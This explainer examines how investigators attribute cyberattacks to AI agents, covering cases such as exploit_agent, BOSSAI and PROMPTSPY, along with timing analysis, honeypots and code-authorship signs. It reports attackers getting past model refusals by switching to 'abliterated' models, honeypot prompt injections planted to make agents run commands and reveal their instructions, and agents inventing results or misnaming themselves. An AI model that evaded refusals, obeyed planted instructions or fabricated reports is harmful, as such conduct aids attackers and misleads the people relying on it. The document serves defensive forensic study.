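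Unit 42's conclusions go further than its evidence in places. Unit 42 describes the workflow as a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", although the recovered session never got past the entry stage. It also credits the agent with hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes, but a simple script can check the software version on 40 servers in a few minutes, and a person could probably have compared the ten products in a day. Unit 42's argument that the failure was narrow is more convincing, because the obstacles were ordinary settings on the targets, and an agent that runs every night will eventually find a server without them.

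Other people's summaries can lose the distinction. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states at the top that the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft, but further down it states that those attacks failed and the manual ones succeeded.

### exploit_agent

In November 2026, Google announced in its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no human involved at any stage. The evidence came from a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that had been left exposed to the internet.

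The server held a framework that Google called exploit_agent, which connected to several hosted and locally run models. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, says it was built to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each security update, draft an exploit for the flaw that the update fixed, and run the exploit automatically. The server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had installed.

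There is evidence that the attackers used the framework. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, mentions an excerpt published by Google in which exploit_agent examines the access controls of a particular version of a WordPress plugin. Whether it worked is harder to assess from outside. According to Matthews, Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, and it noted that some AI-generated exploits fail. The attackers could have stolen the data with exploit_agent or with the password-guessing scripts. A log that showed the framework attacking a website, followed by the arrival of that website's data, would distinguish between the two.

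Google may well have such a log. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". That phrase could describe what the attackers achieved or what they were trying to do. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious in the same article, describing a system built to attempt break-ins without saying that any had succeeded.

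Here, "without a human" describes only the period from the release of an update to the attempted break-in. A person installed the framework and supplied the access keys. A person probably also chose the targets, if Google is right that the operator was mostly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Vanderlee called this the first such case "that we identified", which is a narrower claim than saying it was the first ever. According to CyberInsider, Google had reported in September that it had seen no attackers use autonomous systems end to end to discover and exploit *zero-days* against real targets. Because exploit_agent works from flaws that already have a fix, it does not strictly meet that description.

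The attribution to Russian speakers rests on much weaker evidence. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that it depends on Russian comments in the code. One of them, in a configuration file, is an instruction to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in the chat. Google did not name a group or state. Comments are easy to plant and can be copied along with borrowed code, and a chatbot may have written this one in the language its user was using.

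### The six-hour theft

In the second quarter of 2026, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of passwords and keys belonging to others. Google's investigators found that the attacker had combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written agent instructions. The instructions were plain-text Markdown files. CyberInsider reports that they let the agents manage scans, resolve errors and switch internet addresses without continuous human input.

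Reports differ on what the six hours cover. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) applies the figure to carrying out the campaign. If the figure includes building the operation, some of the time saved came from a chatbot that helped write the tools, which is the second claim. If it covers only the theft, it is better evidence of how fast the agents worked.

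The find best supports the third claim. "Without continuous human input" could still describe an attack in which the attacker checked in every half hour. The instructions alone also can't show that an agent solved a problem by itself. To show that, an investigator needs a log in which a command fails and the agent then tries a different one that nobody had written down.

Google found a similar system, called Recon, on another exposed server. Its folders held agent instructions, a knowledge file and a "memory" directory. Recon was later found as a working dashboard that organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets and checked whether they were valid. The dashboard is evidence that the system was used, which the folders alone would not have shown, since they proved little more than possession. Memory files are especially worth examining because agents use them to keep notes between sessions, and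 conventional scanners don't need them.

The Hacker News reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a China-linked group, of running an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had broken into. In that case, the owner of the cloud account may be able to recover the model's files and perhaps its conversations.

### BOSSAI

In November 2026, the security company Acronis described a much larger collection of agents in *BOSSAI*. A single operator in Taiwan ran 12 agents with separate but overlapping roles. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical and personal data.

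The recovered material includes many refusals. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a flaw. Chinese commercial models also refused, and some of their replies included lectures on the law. The operator had to switch to locally run "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse. These were less capable and made many mistakes.

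A log full of refusals is good evidence of what the attacker wanted, but it counts against the claim that the refusing model carried out the attack. An investigator who searched the BOSSAI files for the names of commercial models would find many next to hacking requests and could easily blame the wrong system. The commercial models still contributed by helping to build the infrastructure, and an accurate attribution would limit their part to that.

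The operator told the agents not to come back with questions. Like any instruction, this is evidence of what the operator intended. Acronis also found that the agents had acted on their own judgement, because they skipped a Honduran military base that they considered out of scope, although the operator might have found it valuable. A decision against the attacker's interests is unusually good evidence of autonomy, since it is hard to see why a human supervisor would have ordered it.

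The case firmly supports the claim that AI carried out steps under human direction, and probably also that it worked without a human for some periods. But the agents sometimes invented results, as Claude had for GTG-1002, so an investigator would want to see the session in which each breach happened and get confirmation from the victim.

### ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and other public frameworks

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Developers have built agent frameworks for this work, and attackers use these frameworks too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident response unit Mandiant, warns of highly automated intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar testing frameworks. Faisal lists CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike AI, CAIRN and PentAGI as other frameworks Google has named.

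Since these frameworks have a legitimate purpose, a copy of ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI on a computer is weak evidence of a crime and even weaker evidence about a particular break-in. If the freight company's investigators found CyberStrikeAI on one of the company's machines, they should first ask whether the company had hired testers that month. If they found it on a suspect's server, they would need the framework's target list and task history to link it to the break-in.

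Attackers used the frameworks differently in Google's other examples. Riley reports that one attacker used CAIRN, a framework of the kind that automates separate steps, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations across Asia for flaws. The aerospace example supports the third claim for the steps that CAIRN performed. The scanning shows that the attacker used a framework against real organisations, but not that the attacker broke into any of them. PentAGI's customisation could also help identify the person responsible, because one attacker's changes are rarer than a program that anyone can download.

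### PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY is Android malware that, while running, sends the contents of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini, a language model, and acts on the reply. Gemini can interpret whatever is on the screen, whereas ordinary phone malware needs fixed instructions for what to press, which may fail on a phone with its buttons elsewhere.

PROMPTSPY's code includes the call to the model, so an analyst who examines the malware can show that it was built to use AI, even without access to the attacker's computer. To show that AI carried out actions on a particular phone, the analyst also needs traces of a run, such as traffic from the malware to Gemini followed by the matching action. Even then, the claim covers only those actions, and the malware's author may still have written all of the code by hand.

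Secure Blink, a security news site, notes that the attackers can remotely replace the Gemini keys in the PROMPTSPY malware. The key in a captured copy may differ from the one a victim's phone used, so a provider who searched only for the captured key could wrongly report that nothing had happened. Google has disabled the accounts and other assets it connected to PROMPTSPY. Gemini is Google's model, so Google could in principle compare a phone's traffic with its own records.

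### What to collect first

Investigators normally start with the evidence that will vanish soonest. With an agent, that order looks roughly like this:

1. The memory of any machine on which the agent is still running. It may hold the current conversation, the keys and parts of a local model's output that the software never saved to disk. Disconnecting the machine from the network usually stops the attack and keeps the memory, while switching the machine off erases it. If the agent is deleting files, stopping it matters more.
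2. Temporary cloud machines, which an attacker can delete with one command. The cloud company can take a snapshot. An attacker's exposed server may also close within hours, but investigators need legal advice before copying from it, and the police or the hosting company may have to do it.
3. Records that other companies hold, including the model provider, the hosting company and any proxy service that relayed the traffic. A request to preserve them should go out on the first day, with the addresses, the time range and an identifier for each key.
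4. The victim's own logs of logins, web requests, network connections and cloud activity. Many systems overwrite these after days or weeks. Extending the period usually takes one change of settings, so it makes sense to do it while the other work is under way.
5. The disks. A full copy is better than a selection of interesting files, because an agent's instructions, memory notes and session logs may be in hidden folders. Investigators should record a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.

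Nobody should restart the agent to see what it does, because it may resume the attack or overwrite its notes. Testing a recovered key is also a bad idea, since it adds the investigator's activity to the account and may be illegal. If a key belongs to the victim, the victim should record its identifier and last use before cancelling it.

In the DeepSeek case, the hacker had emptied exploit folders after use and deleted a file of targets before Unit 42 arrived. Unit 42 could see that a batch attack had taken place, but because of the deletions it could not tell how many computers the attack had hit.

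### Matching a recovered log to a victim's log

A session log becomes much stronger evidence once it matches records that the attacker could not change. To compare them, an investigator first has to align their timestamps. The freight company logged its strange database query at 02:14:07, which we can assume is universal time. A session log from a recovered server shows the same query at 05:13:18. If the server was set to Moscow time, three hours ahead, that is 02:13:18 in universal time, 49 seconds before the company logged the query. The server's clock could have been slow. If so, the other commands in the session should be off by about 49 seconds too.

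A match in time alone can be a coincidence. If suspicious requests reach the company at random, once every ten seconds on average, a given line in the session log has an 18% chance of falling within a second of one of them. If the clock error is known in advance, the chance that ten lines all match by coincidence is about one in 26 million. But an investigator who tries every clock error up to an hour in either direction, second by second, makes about 7,200 attempts, and the chance that at least one produces a false match rises to about one in 3,600. Real attacks come in bursts, which makes accidental matches even more likely. It is therefore best to establish the clock error independently, for instance from a download whose time another company also recorded.

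Investigators next compare internet addresses, which is simple if the victim's log lists the recovered server as the source. Often it doesn't, because the attacker used a proxy, as the DeepSeek hacker did on later visits to a Malaysian government target. In the six-hour theft, the attacks on others came from the first victim's cloud, and the agents kept changing addresses. In such cases, investigators need logs from each machine in between, including port numbers, because many customers can share one internet address at the same time.

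The content of the messages can settle what times and addresses leave uncertain. Commands often contain random file names or odd spellings that should appear in both logs. The server's replies are even more useful. If the session log and the freight company's own log both contain a one-time login token that the company's server generated that night, the agent's software almost certainly received it from the real server and not from a practice copy. To forge the session log afterwards, an attacker would need to have stolen the token. That possibility is one reason to check whether the rest of the session matches, including the commands that failed.

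## Speed and volume of activity in the victim's logs

Most victims have only their own logs, which record the time of each login, command, web request and database query. They never see the provider's records or the attacker's server, so an investigator has to work out from the logs whether a person, conventional automation or an agent issued the commands.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What commonly distorts it |
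|---|---|---|
| Time between commands | Subtract the time of each command from that of the next one in the same session, then look at the median and the spread | Logs that keep only whole seconds, or that record when a command finished |
| Parallel sessions | Go through logins and logouts in order, add one for each login, subtract one for each logout, and note the highest total | Counting every session, including those that never overlapped |
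| Hours without a break | Find the longest period with no gap above a chosen limit, such as 30 minutes | Scheduled jobs that keep running while the attacker sleeps |
| Time from entry to data theft | Subtract the time of the first sign of entry from that of the first transfer of data | Missing early logs, or access that the attacker already had for weeks |
| Total actions | Count the commands that the attacker issued | Counting log lines, since one command can produce thousands |

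Suppose the freight company's logs contain 2,400 commands in 40 minutes, spread evenly over eight simultaneous sessions. That is one command per second overall, or one every eight seconds in each session. Eight people could keep up that pace if most of the commands were short, and so could one script with eight connections.

The average also doesn't show how the commands were spaced. A session with 300 commands in 40 minutes may have had one every eight seconds, or a burst of ten every 80 seconds. Bursts could come from a person who reads the screen and then pastes a prepared block of commands, or from an agent that puts ten commands into each tool call.

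Time from entry to data theft gets the most headlines, but it is easy to misread because people measure it from different start and end points. Campus Technology's *Fast-Moving Ransomware, Router-Based Espionage Threats Target Education and Small-Office Organizations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Microsoft called a ransomware group unusually fast because it had encrypted some victims' files within 24 hours of breaking in. In another ransomware case, Unit 42 reports that an attacker's AI agents took less than ten hours to do work that would normally take human operators around two weeks. That makes the agents about 34 times as fast if two weeks means 336 elapsed hours, or eight times as fast if it means about 80 working hours. The attacker also told Unit 42 about the AI during ransom negotiations, when it had a strong incentive to appear formidable.

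### What speed rules out

A fast typist manages about eight characters a second. If long commands arrive faster than that, nobody typed them live, although somebody may have pasted them. Speed is little help in distinguishing AI from conventional automation, which has outpaced typists for decades. The Slammer worm of January 2003, a few hundred bytes of fixed code, infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within about ten minutes.

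As evidence, high volume and many parallel connections have the same weakness. SecurityScorecard (2025) described a network of hijacked devices that tried stolen passwords on Microsoft 365 accounts and spread out its attempts to avoid locking the accounts. More than 130,000 devices communicated with its control servers during one four-hour period. A network like this also runs through the night, so long hours of activity without a break suggest only that the attacker wasn't one person working alone.

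In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) report that their own GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, as did most of the ordinary scripted bots that attacked their decoy servers.

If anything, extreme speed suggests a script rather than an agent, because an agent has to wait for its model each time it makes a decision. But an agent can also write a script and run it, so a log may contain thousands of rapid commands from a program that a model wrote a minute earlier. The request rates in the GTG-1002 case were informative mainly because Anthropic already knew that the requests went to Claude. A victim that saw the same rates in its logs would know only that the attacker had automated something.

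A slow pace isn't evidence against AI assistance either. Attackers can slow an agent down or make its timing irregular, and its activity may then look like a person's.

### Commands that respond to output

An agent's commands should depend on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a listing on the freight company's server includes a folder with a random name, bk_7f3e, and eleven seconds later a command opens that folder. Whoever or whatever issued the command had used the listing. A script written to open every folder it finds could do this too, but it would also have opened the others.

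Responses to failed commands are more revealing. A simple script that meets an error stops, repeats the command or moves on to the next item on its list. A query for customer records might fail because there is no column called customer_id, with an error message that suggests cust_no. If the same query arrives with cust_no nine seconds later, a simple script is unlikely to have sent it, but a person could easily have made the change in that time. If a 60-line program crashes on an odd date format and a version with a new function for dates arrives nine seconds later, the repair came too quickly for a person to have typed it.

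An agent is the best explanation when speed and repair occur within the same few seconds, because speed is evidence against a person and repair is evidence against a script.

Some conventional tools also react to output. Programs for attacking databases, for example, have long chosen their next query based on the error message. The analyst should therefore look for repairs that a tool's author could not have foreseen, such as new code for a quirk of this particular company's files. A person with a chatbot open in a second window can also make such repairs, pasting in an error and pasting back the corrected code in perhaps half a minute. The human is then issuing the commands, using tools that AI wrote.

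The length of the pauses can help separate these possibilities. A model takes time to start answering, then more time for each word it writes. If it takes two seconds to start and writes 200 characters a second, a 100-character command will follow the previous output after 2.5 seconds and a 4,000-character program after 22 seconds. A typist would need more than eight minutes for the program. A fixed script's pauses don't depend on the length of the next command. Real agents' pauses are less regular than this example, because many models reason for a while before they answer and a busy provider may respond slowly. If all eight sessions stopped when one company's service failed and resumed when it recovered, that would be good evidence of which model the attacker was using.

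At the freight company, the analyst could start with the failures. Say 120 of the 2,400 commands failed. If, after 110 of those failures, the next command was the same one again or the next item on an obvious list, a script probably ran the attack. If the next command corrected the particular fault after 90 of them, a script is unlikely, which leaves agents or eight people. The analyst would then measure the new text in each repair. If a typical repair contained 300 characters of new code and arrived nine seconds after the error, it came about four times faster than a fast typist could have typed it. Eight people could still have pasted code from chatbots, but they would have had to keep up an exhausting pace for 40 minutes.

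This test requires both the commands and their output, but many logs record only the commands. An analyst can sometimes recreate the output by running the harmless commands on a copy of the server restored from the previous night's backup.

If an attacker slows an agent down, the log's timing no longer shows that a person couldn't have done the work by hand, but the repairs still appear in the log. The log then fits a patient human and a slow agent equally well, and the analyst should report both possibilities.

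### Three servers in 13 minutes

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which Microsoft published on 1 December 2026, describes an intrusion that shows both speed and repair. Microsoft has not named the victim, an internet provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attack began in a custom web application on a Linux server. The attackers obtained the access details for a database and queried subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. Within 13 minutes, they had placed webshells on three neighbouring servers.

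A script could match either time. Once the attackers had found a way to upload files to one server, they reused it on others, and sending the same file to three machines takes seconds. Microsoft also measured from the first recovered command, so the attackers may have been inside for longer.

The attackers' reactions to failure are better evidence. When database logins failed, they changed the account, the service name and the routing. They fixed a program that extracted data from text so that it could handle differences in capital letters and spacing, and several addresses at once. They tested a tool for managing network equipment against a simulated reply. When the hacked servers could not connect to the outside directly, the attackers found a neighbouring server that could, and were using it as a relay within minutes. Scripting all of this beforehand would have required detailed knowledge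 of the provider's systems.

A skilled team is harder to rule out. An experienced hacker can build a relay in a few minutes, so the seconds between each failure and its repair matter more than the overall times. Data collection, the spread to other servers and work on the relay also overlapped, which would be hard for one person working by hand but not for three.

Microsoft also had evidence beyond the commands, because the hacked servers communicated with an internet address that hosted a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, the testing framework. Microsoft said this tied the operation to a copy the attackers controlled but "doesn't show how each action was performed", or how the operator and the AI divided the work. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) says Microsoft thinks AI sped up the cycle of failure and repair, but that the evidence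 does not establish full autonomy. The case supports the claim that AI carried out steps under human direction, but does not show whether it ran any part of the intrusion without a human.

Microsoft also found seven other similar intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a retailer and a national rail operator. According to ThreatRoundup, the intrusions were alike in how tasks were named, how commands were written and how quickly the attackers tried, failed and fixed things. Microsoft did not attribute them to one operator, or even confirm that they all involved CyberStrikeAI. This caution makes sense because the attackers may have had only a framework in common.

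### The two-minute database theft

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), published by the security company Sysdig, describes a shorter and faster attack. On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into a server running the Marimo programming notebook and stole two cloud credentials. The attacker used them to fetch a login key, entered a second server with that key, and copied an internal database from it. The work on the second server took 113 seconds.

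Clark concedes that sophisticated scripts are also fast and parallel and can switch internet addresses, so he doesn't rely on speed. For him, the issue is "whether the script was written before the session started" or during the attack.

Clark writes that the whole attack took less than an hour, but the timeline in his article runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, nearly 69 minutes. The timeline shows no activity for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the first session and the first use of a stolen credential. Clark calls this pause a "four-minute gap", perhaps confusing it with the four minutes between the first cloud request and the login to the second server. He suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause. A person may well have done that by hand, so an agent probably did not run the intrusion from start to finish without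 a human.

In those two minutes, the attacker opened eight sessions and issued eight blocks of commands, or about one every 16 seconds. The five blocks for which Clark gives times came between 8 and 22 seconds apart. This is slower than the "sub-second cadence" he describes, but plausible for a model that reads each result and writes the next block. One block was about 270 characters long and came at most 18 seconds after the one before it. Typing it in that time would require at least 180 words a minute, so a human attacker would almost certainly have had to paste it.

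The sessions came from six internet addresses, and an earlier burst of 12 cloud requests came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. The attacker didn't need AI to change addresses, because the traffic went through Cloudflare Workers, a service that can route each request through a different location. Analysts should therefore group commands by login key or account. Counting by address would make one attacker look like many, both here and in the six-hour credential theft.

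Clark's best evidence is that later commands in the attack used the output of earlier ones. One block printed a file containing the database password. The first database command arrived 13 seconds later and used that password. On the cloud account, the attacker picked out one secret 20 seconds after requesting a list of them. Clark admits that a script could do this, but it would need code to read each kind of file it might find.

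Clark's argument from the database tables is weaker. The attacker requested a list of tables, copied one called "credential" eight seconds later, and then copied six tables at once. Clark thinks a model guessed the names, because they mostly resemble those of Langflow, the program for building AI applications, but Langflow has no table called "credential". The attacker may instead have read the names in the list. However, the command for the list, as Clark prints it, has misplaced quotation marks and would have returned an error. If the attacker sent it that way, the names were guesses, but the mistake may have been introduced during publication. Even if the names were guesses, a script with a list of common table names could have made them.

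Clark also points to the form of the commands. They printed dividers between results, limited some results to 30 or 40 lines, and turned off a feature that pauses long output for a human reader. He lists five such signs and argues that together they make AI the clear answer. But the signs are not independent, because anyone who writes commands for another program to read might use several of them. They are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. One of the five is that every command discarded error messages, but the database queries he prints did not, and two of them explicitly kept the errors.

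The case makes it more likely than not that a model wrote the commands during those 113 seconds. Clark goes too far in concluding that neither a careful script nor a human could explain the evidence. He doesn't say whose systems they were, so there is no named owner who could confirm the account.

### Typical errors

Agents also make mistakes that can show up in a victim's logs. If a model invents credentials, as Claude did for GTG-1002, the logs may contain failed logins to accounts that never existed.

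Password-guessing bots constantly produce failed logins like these, but they usually work from lists of stolen or common names. An invented name may fit the victim better. If the attacker opens a file that mentions an account called freight_backup and then tries freight_sync, freight_admin and freight_deploy, the guesses are based on the company's naming habits. A person could make the same guesses, so the log would mainly be evidence that the attacker wasn't using an ordinary list.

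Another typical error is noisy repetition. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which an agent running on Grok 4.6 had to name its model to open a connection. It gave the correct name once, but over the whole run it sent 123 requests under 69 differently written names. A human would probably have stopped much earlier. Otto reports Google's view that automated AI tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces.

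Noise alone is weak evidence, because scanners are noisy too. Broken exploits are also easy to misread. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto writes that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. If one of these turns up in the freight company's logs, AI may have written it, but the attacker could have downloaded it and used an ordinary script to run it against thousands of companies.

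### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract attackers. Its owner can plan a test for AI in advance, for example by planting instructions that a script will ignore but a language model may obey. These instructions are called prompt injections.

Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, ran the best-known early study. They placed decoy servers at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them tempting names that suggested government or defence systems. They planted text in the login message, some files and the output of common commands, with instructions to enter an unusual command, which in one version included the name of the first US president. A visitor who complied then received a request to reveal its original instructions. An ordinary bot would not understand the text, and a person would need several seconds to read and answer it, so the researchers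 counted a visitor as an AI agent if it replied quickly and correctly.

Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and found eight possible agents. One had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a human who had played along. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, only three of which also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, with three addresses accounting for ten of them, so there may have been fewer separate attackers than detections.

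Neither the paper nor the dashboard gives an error rate. If just one attempt in a million passed the test by mistake, about eight of the original 8.1 million would have done so, as many as the study found. The test could also miss any agent that ignored the planted text. The results show that agents were rare in 2024 and 2025 among visitors the test could catch, but they are little evidence about late 2026.

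In *Catching AI red teamers in the wild*, Candela used a decoy website and caught one suspected agent within hours. It made 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between several web tools, extracted fake credentials from hidden comments on the page, and changed strategy midway. The requests came in bursts with a "sawtooth" rhythm. But they averaged only one every 20 seconds, which a person could manage. They also came through an exit point of Tor, an anonymity network whose users share addresses, so more than one visitor may have sent them. Use of the fake credentials would be the best way to link the requests to a single visitor.

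Bait can also separate agents from people, but only roughly. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. The participants saw fake file listings and server logs and marked what they would attack and what looked like a trap. The blog rud.is (2026) reports that the models fell for about 78% of the traps and the humans for about 37%. An agent is therefore about twice as likely as a person to take a given piece of bait. A script that opens every file it finds would take all the bait, so this test does not separate agents from scripts. The models often recognised a trap in their reasoning and attacked it anyway, but a victim's logs would contain only the attack.

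Planted instructions have become less useful since 2024. Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, report that they are generally unreliable against newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately reveal to the agent that the system is hostile. Their own decoys instead require the visitor to provide evidence about itself before it gets what it wants. One offers access keys only after the visitor names its model and writes several short work records in its own words. The researchers compare this writing with samples from known models.

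Other parts of the decoys test the agent software. One holds a request open without answering and records when the visitor gives up, because each program has its own time limit for slow commands. The researchers can also see whether a visitor sends overlapping requests or waits for each answer before sending the next. Some agent programs run several tool calls at once while others run them in order, so parallel activity may come from a setting in one program rather than from several attackers.

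On two of the decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with 7% for random guessing. In a separate test, it picked the right agent program out of four in 92% of runs. But these figures apply only when the visitor is an agent. The writing comparison matches each visitor to the most similar known model, so it would also match a person who filled in the forms to a model. The tests also took place in a laboratory, where the researchers knew which model was behind each visit.

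A model's name in a log may be false. In the experiment, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of an older model. Of the 15 models, 13 identified themselves at least once as a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

When the researchers told six models to conceal their identity, the names the models gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. Attackers can also try to avoid honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the typical clues, and in 19% when they did not. A honeypot may therefore undercount agents used by the most careful attackers.

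## Signs of AI authorship in code and text

Attackers often leave scripts, malware or phishing emails behind, and investigators can examine these even when the logs are missing. Such files bear mainly on the second of the four claims, that AI wrote the tools. Many public attributions rest on them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, listed 289 reported attacks by mid-November 2026. In 110 of them, a credible firm or agency had inferred the use of AI from artefacts such as code or comments. (Some of the 110 involve faked voices or video instead of code.)

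### What analysts look for

Language models learn to code from public programs, documentation and tutorials, and their makers then train them to give answers that people find helpful. Tutorials explain every step because their readers are learning, and helpful answers cover cases the user forgot to mention. Someone writing a script for a single break-in has little reason to explain each step or cover extra cases.

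| Sign | Why models produce it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that explain every step | Tutorials and documentation do the same | The author meant to share or sell the tool |
| Uniform formatting and long, descriptive names | Models follow the commonest conventions | An automatic formatting program, or a tidy programmer |
| Elaborate help menus, logging and error handling | The model doesn't know who will use the program, so it prepares for everyone | Public hacking tools often have them |
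| Functions that nothing uses | The user asks for changes one at a time, and old pieces stay behind | People forget to tidy up too |
| Invented facts | Models write plausible text without checking it | Boasting, or an honest mistake |
| Leftover instructions, replies or placeholders | The attacker pastes in the answer without reading it | An unfinished template that a person wrote |

These signs vary a lot in strength. Explanatory comments are weak evidence because many careful programmers write them. A line like "Here is the corrected version you asked for" at the top of a script is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would type that in their own code. Invented facts can also be strong evidence. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a made-up severity score in a script for bypassing two-factor login.

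Several signs appeared together in Slopoly, a script that a ransomware group used in early 2026 to keep access to a victim's server for more than a week. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* lists extensive comments, logging, error handling, accurately named variables and an unused function. The comments also described the script as "polymorphic", but it could not rewrite its own code, as polymorphic malware does. If the attacker asked a model for polymorphic malware, the model may have supplied the label without the feature. Someone who wrote the script by hand would have known the feature was missing, although malware authors do exaggerate. IBM called AI authorship likely, which seems right.

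Analysts don't always interpret a sign the same way. Slopoly kept a detailed log during a real ransomware attack, but Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) treats verbose debug logging as a mark of research code, on the grounds that no real attacker would leave it on.

Microsoft (2025) used its AI tool Security Copilot to analyze a file attached to phishing emails that it blocked in August 2025. The file was an image that posed as a PDF and hid its malicious code behind business vocabulary. Security Copilot classified the code as probably written by a language model, based on names such as "processBusinessMetricsf43e08", an over-engineered structure, generic comments, a formulaic method of disguise and technical declarations that the attack didn't need. But conventional programs for disguising code also add random characters to names and work in systematic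 steps. Microsoft did not report how often Security Copilot classifies human-written code the same way.

### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations by suspected Russian groups. Both contain decoy code, harmless filler that makes the malicious part harder to find.

Several comments in CANFAIL label particular blocks of code as unused. Google believes that the model wrote these comments after the attackers asked it for large amounts of inactive code. This inference is convincing because a person writing filler to fool an analyst has no reason to label it as filler, whereas a model asked for unused code would naturally describe it that way. Apparently nobody deleted the comments before using the malware. They are almost as informative as a recovered prompt because they show what the attackers asked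 for.

LONGSTREAM, which downloads further malware, checks the computer's daylight-saving status 32 times. Google thinks a model generated this and other filler, which consists of coherent but inactive code for administrative tasks. The repetition alone proves little, because a person could have copied and pasted the code. Programs that insert junk code have also existed for decades, and one with a short list of harmless commands would repeat itself too. The filler's coherence is a better clue, since automatic junk code often makes no sense, but LONGSTREAM is still a weaker case for AI authorship than CANFAIL.

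Google also judged that a model had written the emails that delivered CANFAIL. According to Security Affairs' *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine*, the text appeared machine-written and used formal language and a specific official template. Any competent imitation of an official letter would have both features. Clumsy grammar used to give away many foreign attackers, but clean grammar may come from a language model, a translation program or a native speaker.

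### A 76% score

Darktrace, a security company, analysed a script that exploited a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to install cryptocurrency-mining software. Security Boulevard's *Hackers Use LLM to Create React2Shell Malware* (2026) reports that Darktrace contrasted the script's thorough comments with the quick scripts that people write. The script also contained the phrase "Educational/Research Purpose Only", which Darktrace took as a sign that the attacker had tricked a model into helping by calling the request educational. However, people who publish hacking tools have long added such disclaimers, and a model trained on their projects might add one even if the attacker never made that claim.

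Darktrace then ran parts of the script through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. SecurityBuzz's *How a Single AI Prompt Built a 90-Host Botnet* reports a 76% chance of AI authorship, with moderate confidence. Mexico Business News' *LLMs Make Advanced Cyberattacks Accessible to Anyone* reports the same result as confirmation "with a high degree of confidence". Even the 76% is hard to interpret, because GPTZero is mainly a detector for ordinary prose. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven such detectors on code and found that they transferred poorly.

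### How well detectors work

Some detectors identify AI-written code very accurately in laboratory tests. *Detection of LLM-Generated Java Code Using Discretized Nested Bigrams* (2025) reports more than 96% accuracy on 976 Java files, where the machine-written code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 99% on 76,089 files, where it came from GPT-4o.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, trained a classifier to distinguish 411 programs by nine open-weight models from 117 answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with 78% for always answering "model". It relied mostly on the length of the code, the presence of functions and the number of imported libraries. But Rashidi had asked the models for complete solutions, whereas people on Stack Overflow often post only the part that answers a question.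 The classifier may therefore have learned to distinguish whole programs from fragments, and it might mislabel a complete hacking tool written by a person as machine-made.

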